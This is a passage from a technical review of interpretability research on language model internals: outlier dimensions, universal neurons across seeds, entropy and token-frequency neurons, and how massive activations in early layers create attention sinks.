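Suppose $h_i$ is about 20 whatever the text. The first part is then nearly fixed for each token and depends only on the token's entry in column $i$. If the entry is 0.10 for "the", 0.08 for "and" and −0.05 for some rare word, the outlier dimension adds 2.0 to the logit of "the", adds 1.6 to the logit of "and" and subtracts 1.0 from the rare word's. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, so in every context the gap of 3.0 between "the" and the rare word makes "the" about 20 times more likely relative to the rare word than it would otherwise be. Because $h_i$ is large,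 small differences between the entries in column $i$ are enough to shift the relative probabilities of tokens across the whole vocabulary.

In an idealized case the result is exact. If $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training text and $u_{t,i} = k \log f_t$ for some constant $k$, the outlier dimension multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by

$$e^{h_i k \log f_t} = f_t^{\,h_i k}.$$

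When $h_i k = 1$ and the other dimensions add nothing, the model predicts each token with exactly its training frequency. The relationship is less exact in real models, where Macocco and colleagues found that the entries in many outlier columns correlate with token frequency, positively in some columns and negatively in others, while those in ordinary columns mostly do not. A negative correlation has the same effect if $h_i$ is also negative.

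The outlier dimensions add a constant bias towards common words, and the rest of the vector overrides it when the context requires a rarer one. In passages after which Pythia-12B predicts "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as in passages where the model predicts "the". The model still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions together favoured it by more. The same pattern held for other tokens and for the other four models in the main group.

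Checkpoints from the training of Pythia-12B show that the model favored common words before it developed many outlier dimensions. After 500 steps it had only one outlier dimension but already overpredicted words such as "the", "and" and "of". A sizeable group of outlier dimensions appeared at around step 3,000, and only later did zeroing them substantially worsen the model's predictions. Training apparently moved the existing preference into these dimensions, which may have left the others free to track context.

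Three of the eight models do not fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel out, and zeroing them barely affects accuracy. In StableLM 2 12B, zeroing them does serious damage but makes predictions less varied. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is common but "by no means necessary".

### Different dimensions under one name

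These studies use "frequency" in two senses. Puccetti and colleagues measured the frequency of the token the model is reading, and Macocco and colleagues measured that of the token it is about to predict. Their ablations also had opposite effects. Removing the outlier dimensions made BERT predict common words more often, but made the models Macocco and colleagues studied predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different architecture and definitions may explain this. Another likely reason is where the ablation takes place. Disabling a dimension in every layer of BERT disrupts attention, and a model that can no longer use context may fall back on common words. Zeroing a dimension after the last layer leaves attention intact and removes only that dimension's direct effect on the logits.

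Dettmers and colleagues attribute the failure of 8-bit arithmetic in OPT models with 6.7 billion or more parameters to outlier dimensions. Yet zeroing the last-layer outliers of OPT-13B lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The outliers that disrupt 8-bit arithmetic inside the model evidently don't make it predict frequent words by default at its output.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, use a third definition, which selects a different set of dimensions. They count a dimension as an outlier if its variance is more than five times the average. A dimension fixed at 50 for every input would fail this test because it has no variance, though it would easily pass the others. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks, then tried to predict each answer by applying a cutoff to the highest-variance dimension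 alone. This worked nearly as well as the whole model for GPT-2 (an average score of 79.7 against 81.9) but much worse for BERT (69.4 against 83.6).

This shows that one dimension can encode the answer after fine-tuning, but not that it encoded anything about the task beforehand. Fine-tuning on a yes-or-no task pushes the model's representations of the two answers apart, so a dimension that separates them well tends to have high variance for that reason alone.

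The evidence suggests that there are at least two kinds of outlier dimension. Some stay large through many layers and affect attention, as the ablations in BERT and in *LLM.int8()* show. Qiu and colleagues' residual sinks, whose proposed function is to rescale the rest of the vector, are probably of this kind. Others appear mainly in the last layer and favour predicting common tokens by default, much as token-frequency neurons do. Macocco and colleagues leave open whether these dimensions and neurons reflect the same mechanism.

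Some words are more common than others in text, so favoring common words by default should help any model predict the next token. The early Pythia checkpoints and the exceptions among the eight models show that a model does not have to store this default in outlier dimensions. The default is therefore likely to vary less across architectures than the dimensions that often implement it.

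## Comparing separately trained models: neurons that recur

The surveys compare models that differ in many ways at once. A more direct test of recurrence is to train one architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, and see which parts are similar across the resulting models. Gurnee and colleagues applied this test to single neurons.

### Matching neurons across five random seeds

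They used five copies each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which researchers at Stanford had trained from scratch on web text. Let $v_i$ be the activity of neuron $i$ in one copy and $v_j$ that of neuron $j$ in another. Their correlation is

$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where the average runs over all tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The value is 1 if the two neurons always rise and fall together, and 0 if their activity is unrelated.

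The text came from the Pile, a mixed public collection, in sequences of 512 tokens. The researchers left out line breaks and beginning-of-text markers so that the extreme values at the start of a text could not dominate the correlations. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of copies gives almost 10 billion correlations.

A neuron counts as universal if its correlation with its best match exceeds the random-mixture baseline by more than 0.5 on average. For example, a neuron with an average best-match correlation of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.25 passes, and one with values of 0.70 and 0.30 does not. Because no correlation exceeds 1, a neuron with a baseline of 0.5 or more cannot pass. The test therefore misses any neuron that follows a signal so widespread in its layer that random mixtures follow it too.

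| Model | Layers | Neurons | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% |

The GPT-2 Medium figure is calculated from the paper's count of 1,253 neurons (the paper prints 1.23%). Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't fully explain the differences, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons.

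A neuron that has a good match in one copy usually has one in all the others. For universal neurons, the best correlation is on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tend to be at similar depths.

### What universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The activity of other neurons, measured before the activation function, roughly follows a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Since weight decay penalizes large weights throughout training, these neurons probably help the model enough to offset the penalty.

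To find out what the neurons detect, the researchers inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives a yes-or-no answer $y$ for every token, such as whether it contains a digit. If $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the answer yes, the test's score for a neuron with activity $v$ is

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

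The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the answer explains. It would be 1 if the neuron had one fixed value on every yes and another on every no. The tests and the manual inspection suggested these families:

| Family | Active when | Where most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | The current token is a particular word or word piece | First two layers |
| Alphabet | The current token is a particular letter or, more weakly, begins with it | A subtype of single-token neurons |
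| Position | The token is at certain positions in the text | First three layers |
| Previous-token | The token before has some property, such as containing a comma | Fifth to seventh layers |
| Syntax | The token is, for example, a negation, a plural or a certain verb form | Throughout the model |
| Topic | The text is about medicine or places in Canada, for example, or is not in English | Not stated |

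Single-token neurons were the most common. A common word such as "on" can occupy four vocabulary entries, with or without a capital and a preceding space, and these neurons respond to different combinations of the variants. They therefore don't simply duplicate the embedding, which already identifies the token, and Gurnee and colleagues interpret them as an extension of it. Alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 letters.

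Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in the same model. Few of these have the same weights, so they may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones, or they may act as a group whose errors average out.

### Neurons that act on tokens or attention heads

Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by which logits their output weights raise or lower. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for instance tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons raise the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest. Nearly all universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these types.

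Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model, and suppression neurons become much more common just before the end. All five copies of GPT-2 Medium show this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters mostly do too. Suppression neurons are most active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. The researchers suggest that these neurons correct overconfident predictions, for example when the next token is plausibly but not certainly a year.

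Attention-deactivating neurons act on heads instead of tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output from the beginning-of-text marker has a norm 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. A head that attends only to the marker is therefore almost switched off. Gurnee and colleagues scored each neuron $n$ against each later head by

$$s_n = w_{\text{out}} \cdot \left(W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{marker}}\right),$$

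where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1, $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix and $k_{\text{marker}}$ is the head's key at the marker. A high score means that the neuron's output turns the query towards that key.

Deleting the contribution of one high-scoring neuron in the fifth layer to the input of one head in the next layer made that head attend less to the marker and produce a larger output. A neuron of this type would not have this role in a model without attention sinks.

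Gurnee and colleagues say that universal neurons include attention-deactivating neurons and the entropy neurons described next. But they found their examples by examining the weights of single models, and they do not report how closely each example matches a neuron in the models trained from other seeds. The evidence that these two types recur across seeds is therefore less detailed than the evidence for the families in the table.

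### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

In the copy of GPT-2 Medium that Gurnee and colleagues studied most closely, one last-layer neuron had the 15th-largest weights in the model and the most uniform direct effect on logits of any neuron. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the neuron seemed to do almost nothing, even though its large weights incurred a high weight-decay penalty. When the researchers artificially increased its activation, the model's predictions became less certain, but the ranking of tokens changed little.

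Stolfo and colleagues worked out the mechanism, mainly in GPT-2 Small. Its unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition ranks 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream by how strongly movement along each one changes the logits. The values drop almost to zero near the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions barely affect the logits. If the columns of $V_0$ are these weak directions, the share of a neuron's output that lies in them is

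$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} \rVert}.$$

All six selected entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Their output still adds to the vector's length, so the final normalization shrinks the rest of the vector more.

Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has four dimensions and the vocabulary three tokens, "Smith", "Jones" and "table". The unembedding matrix multiplies the first three dimensions by 3 to get the three logits and gives the fourth a weight of zero. Before the final normalization, the residual stream is $(4, 2, -4, 0)$. Its root mean square is $\sqrt{36/4} = 3$, so the normalized vector is $(1.33, 0.67, -1.33, 0)$ and the logits are 4, 2 and −4.

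Now an entropy neuron adds 8 to the fourth dimension. The root mean square becomes $\sqrt{100/4} = 5$, and all three logits shrink to 60% of their previous values:

| Next token | Logit, neuron off | Logit, neuron on | Probability, neuron off | Probability, neuron on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 4.0 | 2.4 | 88.1% | 76.4% |
| Jones | 2.0 | 1.2 | 11.9% | 23.0% |
| table | −4.0 | −2.4 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

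If the correct token is "Smith", the loss (the negative logarithm of its probability) rises from 0.13 to 0.27. If it is "table", the loss falls from 8.13 to 5.07. The neuron raises the loss slightly when the model is confident and right, and lowers it much more when the model is confident and wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in neuron 2378 of the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons.

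Neuron 2378 is especially active in repeated text. When GPT-2 Small reads the same 100 tokens twice, it predicts the second copy with high confidence. When the researchers kept the neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. With naturally repeated phrases, entropy fell by up to 20%.

Induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, partly control neuron 2378. Forcing three of these heads to attend only to the first token reduced the neuron's activity almost to its level in the first copy.

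Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, though their strength varied. The final normalization accounts for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, a training technique that sets random values to zero, may be part of the reason. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced set of weak directions. This fits the difference between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, since GPT-2 used dropout and the standard Pythia-160M did not. However, Stolfo and colleagues did not test whether dropout produces more entropy neurons.

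### How a token-frequency neuron shifts the output

Token-frequency neurons change the logits directly. If $p_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training text, the token-frequency direction has one entry per token:

$$v_t = \log p_t - \text{mean}(\log p).$$

Common tokens have positive entries in $v$, and very rare ones have negative entries. If one token is 100 times as common as another, adding $0.5\,v$ to the logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $100^{0.5} = 10$, in favor of the more common token. Subtracting $0.5\,v$ divides that ratio by 10.

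To measure how much of a neuron's effect runs along this direction, Stolfo and colleagues first replaced its activity with its average and recorded how much the loss changed, up or down. They then repeated the ablation but restored the original component of the logits along $v$. If $l$ is the original vector of logits and $l'$ the vector after ablation, the corrected logits are

$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{l \cdot v - l' \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

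If the loss changes by 0.10 after the plain ablation and by 0.04 after the corrected one, 60% of the neuron's effect on the loss comes through the token-frequency direction.

Stolfo and colleagues used Pythia models because their training data is public. In Pythia 410M, less certain predictions tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies. The clearest example of a neuron that lowers confidence, neuron 417 of the last layer, brings the output closer to these frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, although such a neuron would be expected to favour common tokens. The researchers infer that the model overpredicts common tokens on average, so moving towards the true frequencies means predicting them less. Last-layer outlier dimensions that favour frequent tokens may contribute to this excess, but the study did not examine them.

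GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B both have neurons with about 60% of their effect along the token-frequency direction. In Pythia 1B, ablating these neurons changes the distance between the output and the token frequencies about as much as ablating entropy neurons does. In GPT-2 Small, ablating entropy neurons changes it much more. The GPT-2 measurement is less exact because it uses frequencies estimated from 500 million tokens of similar web text.

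### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared the same five copies of GPT-2 Small at three points in training. They used 5 million tokens and scored each pair of models separately, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
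|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons grows slowly at any threshold, although the choice of threshold changes the share almost fivefold. More than 80% of universal neurons are still universal at the next checkpoint. This persistence is lowest in the early middle layers and exceeds 90% near the end of the model. The study does not show when or how universal neurons form, because its first checkpoint is already a quarter of the way through training.

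Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. Zeroing "all non-universal neurons" changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, the second result is hard to believe, because it would mean that the model hardly needs about 95% of its neurons. The control group may have been smaller than the description implies, but the paper does not make its size clear. Even a control group the same size as the universal group would not be ideal, because universal neurons tend to have larger weights and removing them would do more damage for that reason alone.

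### Doubts about entropy neurons

If entropy neurons work through the final normalization, they should stop working when that normalization is removed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). LayerNorm divides each vector by its own standard deviation. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The final model's loss on held-out web text was only 0.025 higher than the loss of a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact.

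The same three neurons ranked as the strongest entropy neurons before and after LayerNorm was removed. Replacing their activity with its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. This strongly supports the proposed mechanism, and it also shows that a neuron can keep the characteristic weights of an entropy neuron after it has lost that function.

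The altered model was overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons only partly explains this. The altered model's neurons came from a model trained with LayerNorm, so the experiment does not show whether a model trained without normalization from the start would learn another way to regulate its confidence.

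The definition of entropy neurons has also changed between studies. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in GPT-2, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that write into the weak directions have smaller weights than other neurons, so the paper dropped large weights as a criterion. Large weights were the original reason to think that entropy neurons mattered, so it is less clear that the Llama 3 neurons are the same type.

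Their experiment used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They replaced the activity of the entropy neurons with its average and recorded whether the model copied the false answer. In Phi-1.5, 0.4% of the prompts that had produced the learned answer switched to the copied one, compared with 0.2% when they did the same to random neurons. Among prompts that had produced neither answer, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2% of the prompts that had produced neither answer switched when they averaged the entropy neurons.

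Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The effects are small, and in Mistral 7B and Pythia-1.4B they lie within the range for random neurons, with 7% to 9% of the random groups changing the model's answers at least as often as the entropy neurons did. The mechanism would also produce small effects, because the model always gave its top-ranked token, and a neuron that only rescales the logits should hardly ever change which token ranks first.

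Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten entropy neurons in each model and found that the sets for base and post-trained versions overlapped heavily, with similar weights. Since post-trained models inherit their weights from the base model, this overlap is not evidence that entropy neurons recur across separately trained models. The comparison also covers only weights, so the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training.

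### Same architecture, same data

The five copies of GPT-2 share their vocabulary, training text and architecture, and any of these could explain the matches. A neuron for the word "on", for example, requires a vocabulary that contains "on" and training text that uses it often. Pythia-160M has a similar share of universal neurons to GPT-2 Medium, despite different training data and a different way of representing position, so universal neurons are not limited to one training recipe. But Gurnee and colleagues compared Pythia models only with each other, so the similar share does not mean that Pythia and GPT-2 have the same neurons. Comparing activity token by token across model families is difficult because their vocabularies differ.

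Most neurons do not recur even under these favourable conditions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. Research on rare tokens leads to a similar view. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found neurons that influence the prediction of rare tokens unusually strongly. These neurons become distinct during training and tend to be active together. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) concludes that models spread the processing of rare tokens across many neurons rather than confining it to a separate module.

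Separately trained models may have more in common at levels other than the individual neuron. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared how attention heads respond to different types of token in four models trained from different seeds. The large-scale arrangement of these responses was strikingly similar in all four, with some unexplained differences in detail. Models can also be compared using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature can combine many neurons, so two models could share it even if none of their neurons match. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues (2025), who used this method and found significant alignment between the features of different language models.

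None of this evidence about neurons comes from a current large model. The largest model in the seed comparisons is GPT-2 Medium, with about 400 million parameters, because training several large models just to vary the seed is expensive. The largest model in the ablation studies of entropy neurons is Llama 3 8B.

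## Tracing the weights: how a massive activation forms and becomes a sink

Surveys show that massive activations and attention sinks tend to fall on the same tokens, and that in Llama 2 7B the sink appears one layer after the massive activation. In 2026, several groups traced the computation through the weights of trained models, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, to find out how a massive activation could lead to a sink. They describe four steps. Early attention treats the first token differently from all others, a step-up layer turns this difference into a huge value, the residual stream carries the value through the middle layers, and normalization turns it into a key that many queries match. The groups disagree mostly about the first two steps.

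### Why the first position

Because the first token can attend only to itself, every head returns that token's own value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to one matrix. If $x_1$ is the normalized residual stream at the first token, and $W_V^{(m)}$ and $W_O^{(m)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $m$, the block adds

$$\sum_{m} W_O^{(m)} W_V^{(m)} x_1 = W_{VO}\,x_1.$$

The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same in every prompt, while the attention output at a later token depends on the tokens before it. Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that this fixed matrix moves first tokens towards a "trigger direction" in the residual stream, to which the step-up layer responds strongly. That would explain why almost any vocabulary item sets off a massive activation in first position but rarely does so later. However, a fixed matrix can still send different inputs in different directions, so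 its being fixed does not by itself explain why nearly all tokens end up near the trigger direction when attention does not mix them with other tokens.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, start from the fact that averaging reduces variation. Suppose the value vectors of different tokens vary independently, and each entry has variance $\sigma^2$. For fixed attention weights, the output of a head at token $t$ then has variance

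$$\sigma^2 \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_{t,j}^2.$$

At the first token the sum is 1. If the 16th token spreads its attention evenly, the sum is $16 \times (1/16)^2 = 1/16$, so the standard deviation of its output is a quarter as large. When the researchers fed random tokens to Llama 2 7B, the attention output in layer 2 did vary far more at the first position than at later ones. The output matrix preserves the difference because its weights tend to be larger for the entries that vary most at the first token.

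They then tried to turn the 11th token into a sink. It became one when they stopped it from attending to anything but itself. It also became one when they left its attention weights alone and enlarged the difference between its attention output $o$ and the average value vector $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu).$$

Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not produce a sink. It enlarges the deviation from the average by the same factor as the other operation, but it also enlarges the average. So the part specific to the token has to be large compared with the part that all tokens share, and a long vector alone is not enough. "Variance" is a slightly misleading name for this, since the step-up layer receives one vector at a time, and a single vector has no variance across texts.

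*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested another possible cause, the rotation of queries and keys by position (RoPE). In one experiment, they gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In another, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The table gives the share of heads with a sink at the relevant position, for 64-token texts without a beginning-of-text marker.

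| Model | First token, unaltered | First token, key rotated | 16th token, unaltered | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Rotating the key makes little difference in the four models that already have a strong sink, although the experiment does not change the rotation of the queries. Forcing the 16th token to attend to itself creates a sink there in all five models, but the sink is weak in Mistral. Doing so only in layers 1 to 3 produces 90–93% of the full effect, while doing so only in middle or late layers produces almost none. This is expected if the decisive event happens in an early step-up layer.

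Kiya and colleagues attribute the effect to "value-non-mixing", meaning that the attention output is a single value vector. To test this without changing the attention weights, they used texts in which one token repeats, as Gu and colleagues had done. Values are unmixed at every position in such a text, and in Llama 3.2 3B massive activations appeared at all of them. When they inserted one different token early in the text, massive activations remained at the positions before it and weakened after it, where the values mix. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B behaved similarly. The effect was weaker in Mistral, and in Pythia-1B at most 0.6% of heads had a sink on the first token, even though forced self-attention had worked well in that model.

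The variance and non-mixing accounts make the same prediction in most of these experiments. When a token attends only to itself or is repeated, its value stays unmixed and also avoids the averaging that reduces variation. The experiment that enlarges a token's deviation distinguishes the two accounts, because the 11th token became a sink even though its output was still a mixture of several values. Strict non-mixing is therefore sufficient in several models but not necessary, and a large deviation from the average looks like the more general condition. Neither account explains why tokens that deviate in different ways should all approach the same trigger direction. Training must have produced weights that map them there, but analyzing a finished model cannot show how.

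A token's identity, as well as its position, can make it a sink. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the beginning-of-text marker with the 16th token, Llama 2 7B had two sinks, with 91.8% of heads over the threshold at the first position and 76.0% at the marker. In Mistral 7B the sink mostly moved with the marker, with 63.8% of heads over the threshold there and 16.8% at the first position. This fits the earlier finding in *House of Cards* that some ordinary first tokens in Mistral 7B trigger neither a massive activation nor a sink.

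Sun and colleagues propose a related mechanism for periods and line breaks. The embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the learned gains of RMSNorm, so they come out of the early normalization steps unusually large. In many early heads, a delimiter then attends mostly to itself, which leaves its value nearly unmixed with those of other tokens, much like a first token's value. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their own account covers sinks that occur naturally in the middle of a text.

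### The step-up layer as a quadratic amplifier

After early attention, the first token's vector is unusual but not yet very large. The feed-forward block of the step-up layer makes it so. Let $h$ be the normalized vector that enters this block. For neuron $i$, let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be its rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $w_{k,i}$ be the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects it to dimension $k$. The block then adds to dimension $k$

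$$y_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h).$$

If SiLU acts as the identity here, as it nearly does for large positive inputs, each term is a product of two projections of the same vector, and the sum is a quadratic form:

$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{k,i}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^{\top} S_k\, h, \qquad S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_{k,i}\left(g_i u_i^{\top} + u_i g_i^{\top}\right).$$

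A symmetric matrix such as $S_k$ has perpendicular directions $s_j$ of length 1, its eigenvectors, each with a strength $\lambda_j$, its eigenvalue. In these terms the quadratic form is

$$h^{\top} S_k\, h = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j \cdot h)^2.$$

Sun and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for Llama 2 7B. In the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so only its term matters. Write $\lambda$ and $s$ for this eigenvalue and its direction, and $\theta$ for the angle between $s$ and $h$. With the gain absorbed into the weights, RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so $s \cdot h = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ and

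$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

The paper prints $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ as its last step, which drops the square and does not follow from the line before. The square makes a considerable difference. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\lambda = 2$, a vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d} = 1/64$ with $s$, which gives an output of about 2. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 gives 2,048. Making the cosine 32 times larger makes the output 1,024 times larger, so moderate alignment with the trigger direction is enough to separate one token sharply from all the others.

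The dimensions with massive activations in Llama 2 7B have different eigenvalues but share nearly the same direction $s$. This explains several regularities from the surveys. A token that aligns with $s$ produces massive activations in all these dimensions together. The ratios between them stay nearly fixed because $(s \cdot h)^2$ cancels, leaving only the ratio of the eigenvalues. Few tokens have massive activations because few align with $s$, and few dimensions have them because very few of the matrices $S_k$ are large.

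### Super weights and super neurons

A single neuron can do most of this work. If its gate and up weights point in the same direction $s$, with lengths $a$ and $b$, the neuron contributes

$$w_{k,i}\,a\,b\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

to dimension $k$, which is already the whole formula with $\lambda = w_{k,i}\,a\,b$. Sun and colleagues found this arrangement in Llama 2 7B: a few abnormally large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$, attached to neurons whose gate and up weights are almost parallel. They note that it agrees with earlier observations by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. What super weights add to the account is an address. They trace a massive activation to particular numbers in the weight matrices instead of to a layer as a whole.

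In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues found one such neuron, number 7890 in layer 2, which they call a super neuron. Its gate and up weights are exceptionally large. The first token's vector aligns well with the gate weights and produces a very large value through the up weights, while later tokens barely activate the neuron. Most of its output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions where the 2024 survey found the model's massive activations.

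The weights also explain why the ratios between massive activations stay the same from token to token. When one neuron dominates, it adds the same column of $W_{\text{down}}$ every time, multiplied by a number that depends on the token. That number scales every dimension by the same factor.

### What sets off the step-up layer

Mao and colleagues challenged part of this account in October 2026. They tested whether SiLU acts as the identity by comparing its input and output across all the neurons of the step-up layer at the first token. If it did, the two vectors would have equal lengths and a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 1. They also found that, in each of six models, the first token's input to this layer stands out in one dimension, which is always the same for a given model.

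| Model | Step-up layer | Triggering dimension | Required sign | Main neurons | Gate: cosine | Gate: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
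| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the identity assumption is approximately valid only in Llama 2 7B, the model that Sun and colleagues mainly used to explain the mechanism. The DeepSeek model, a fine-tuned Llama, comes close to satisfying it, but the two Qwen models are far from doing so. Two different methods have now identified neuron 7890 in Llama 2 7B, which is good evidence that it matters. The massive activations do not appear in the triggering dimension, 310.

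In Llama 3.2 1B, dimension 894 is about 8.8 at the first token of a random text, while every other dimension stays below 2. At the other four tokens, dimension 894 lies between −0.8 and 1.0. To check that this dimension helps cause massive activations and doesn't just mark where they form, the researchers fed the step-up layer random vectors and moved each vector's largest entry to a chosen dimension. Massive activations appeared when that entry was in dimension 894, but not when it was in dimension 0 or 1742.

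Their derivation also ends in a square. Suppose the triggering dimension has value $x$ and the rest of the vector stays fixed. For large positive $x$, the gate of each neuron either opens and passes on something proportional to $x$, or closes and passes on almost nothing. The up weights contribute another factor of $x$. With $g_j$ and $u_j$ now standing for neuron $j$'s gate and up weights at the triggering dimension, and $w_j$ for its column of $W_{\text{down}}$, the output approaches

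$$x^2 \sum_{j:\,g_j > 0} g_j\,u_j\,w_j.$$

In Llama 3.2 1B, neuron 1417 accounts for almost all of this sum. Its output weights already resemble a massive activation, with a few huge entries and small values elsewhere.

The two accounts are therefore more similar than the dispute suggests. If the trigger direction $s$ lies almost along one axis, then $s \cdot h$ is roughly proportional to $x$, and both formulas give quadratic growth. The failed test also covers thousands of neurons, though only a few produce the massive activation. SiLU can be close to the identity for those few while suppressing most of the others. The objection does rule out, at least for the Qwen models, a formula that sums over every neuron as if every gate were open.

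Because the gate can close, the output also depends on the sign of $h$, whereas a pure square gives the same output for $h$ and $-h$. Mao and colleagues found that massive activations in Llama 3.2 1B appeared when they set dimension 894 of the first token to 25 and disappeared when they set it to −25.

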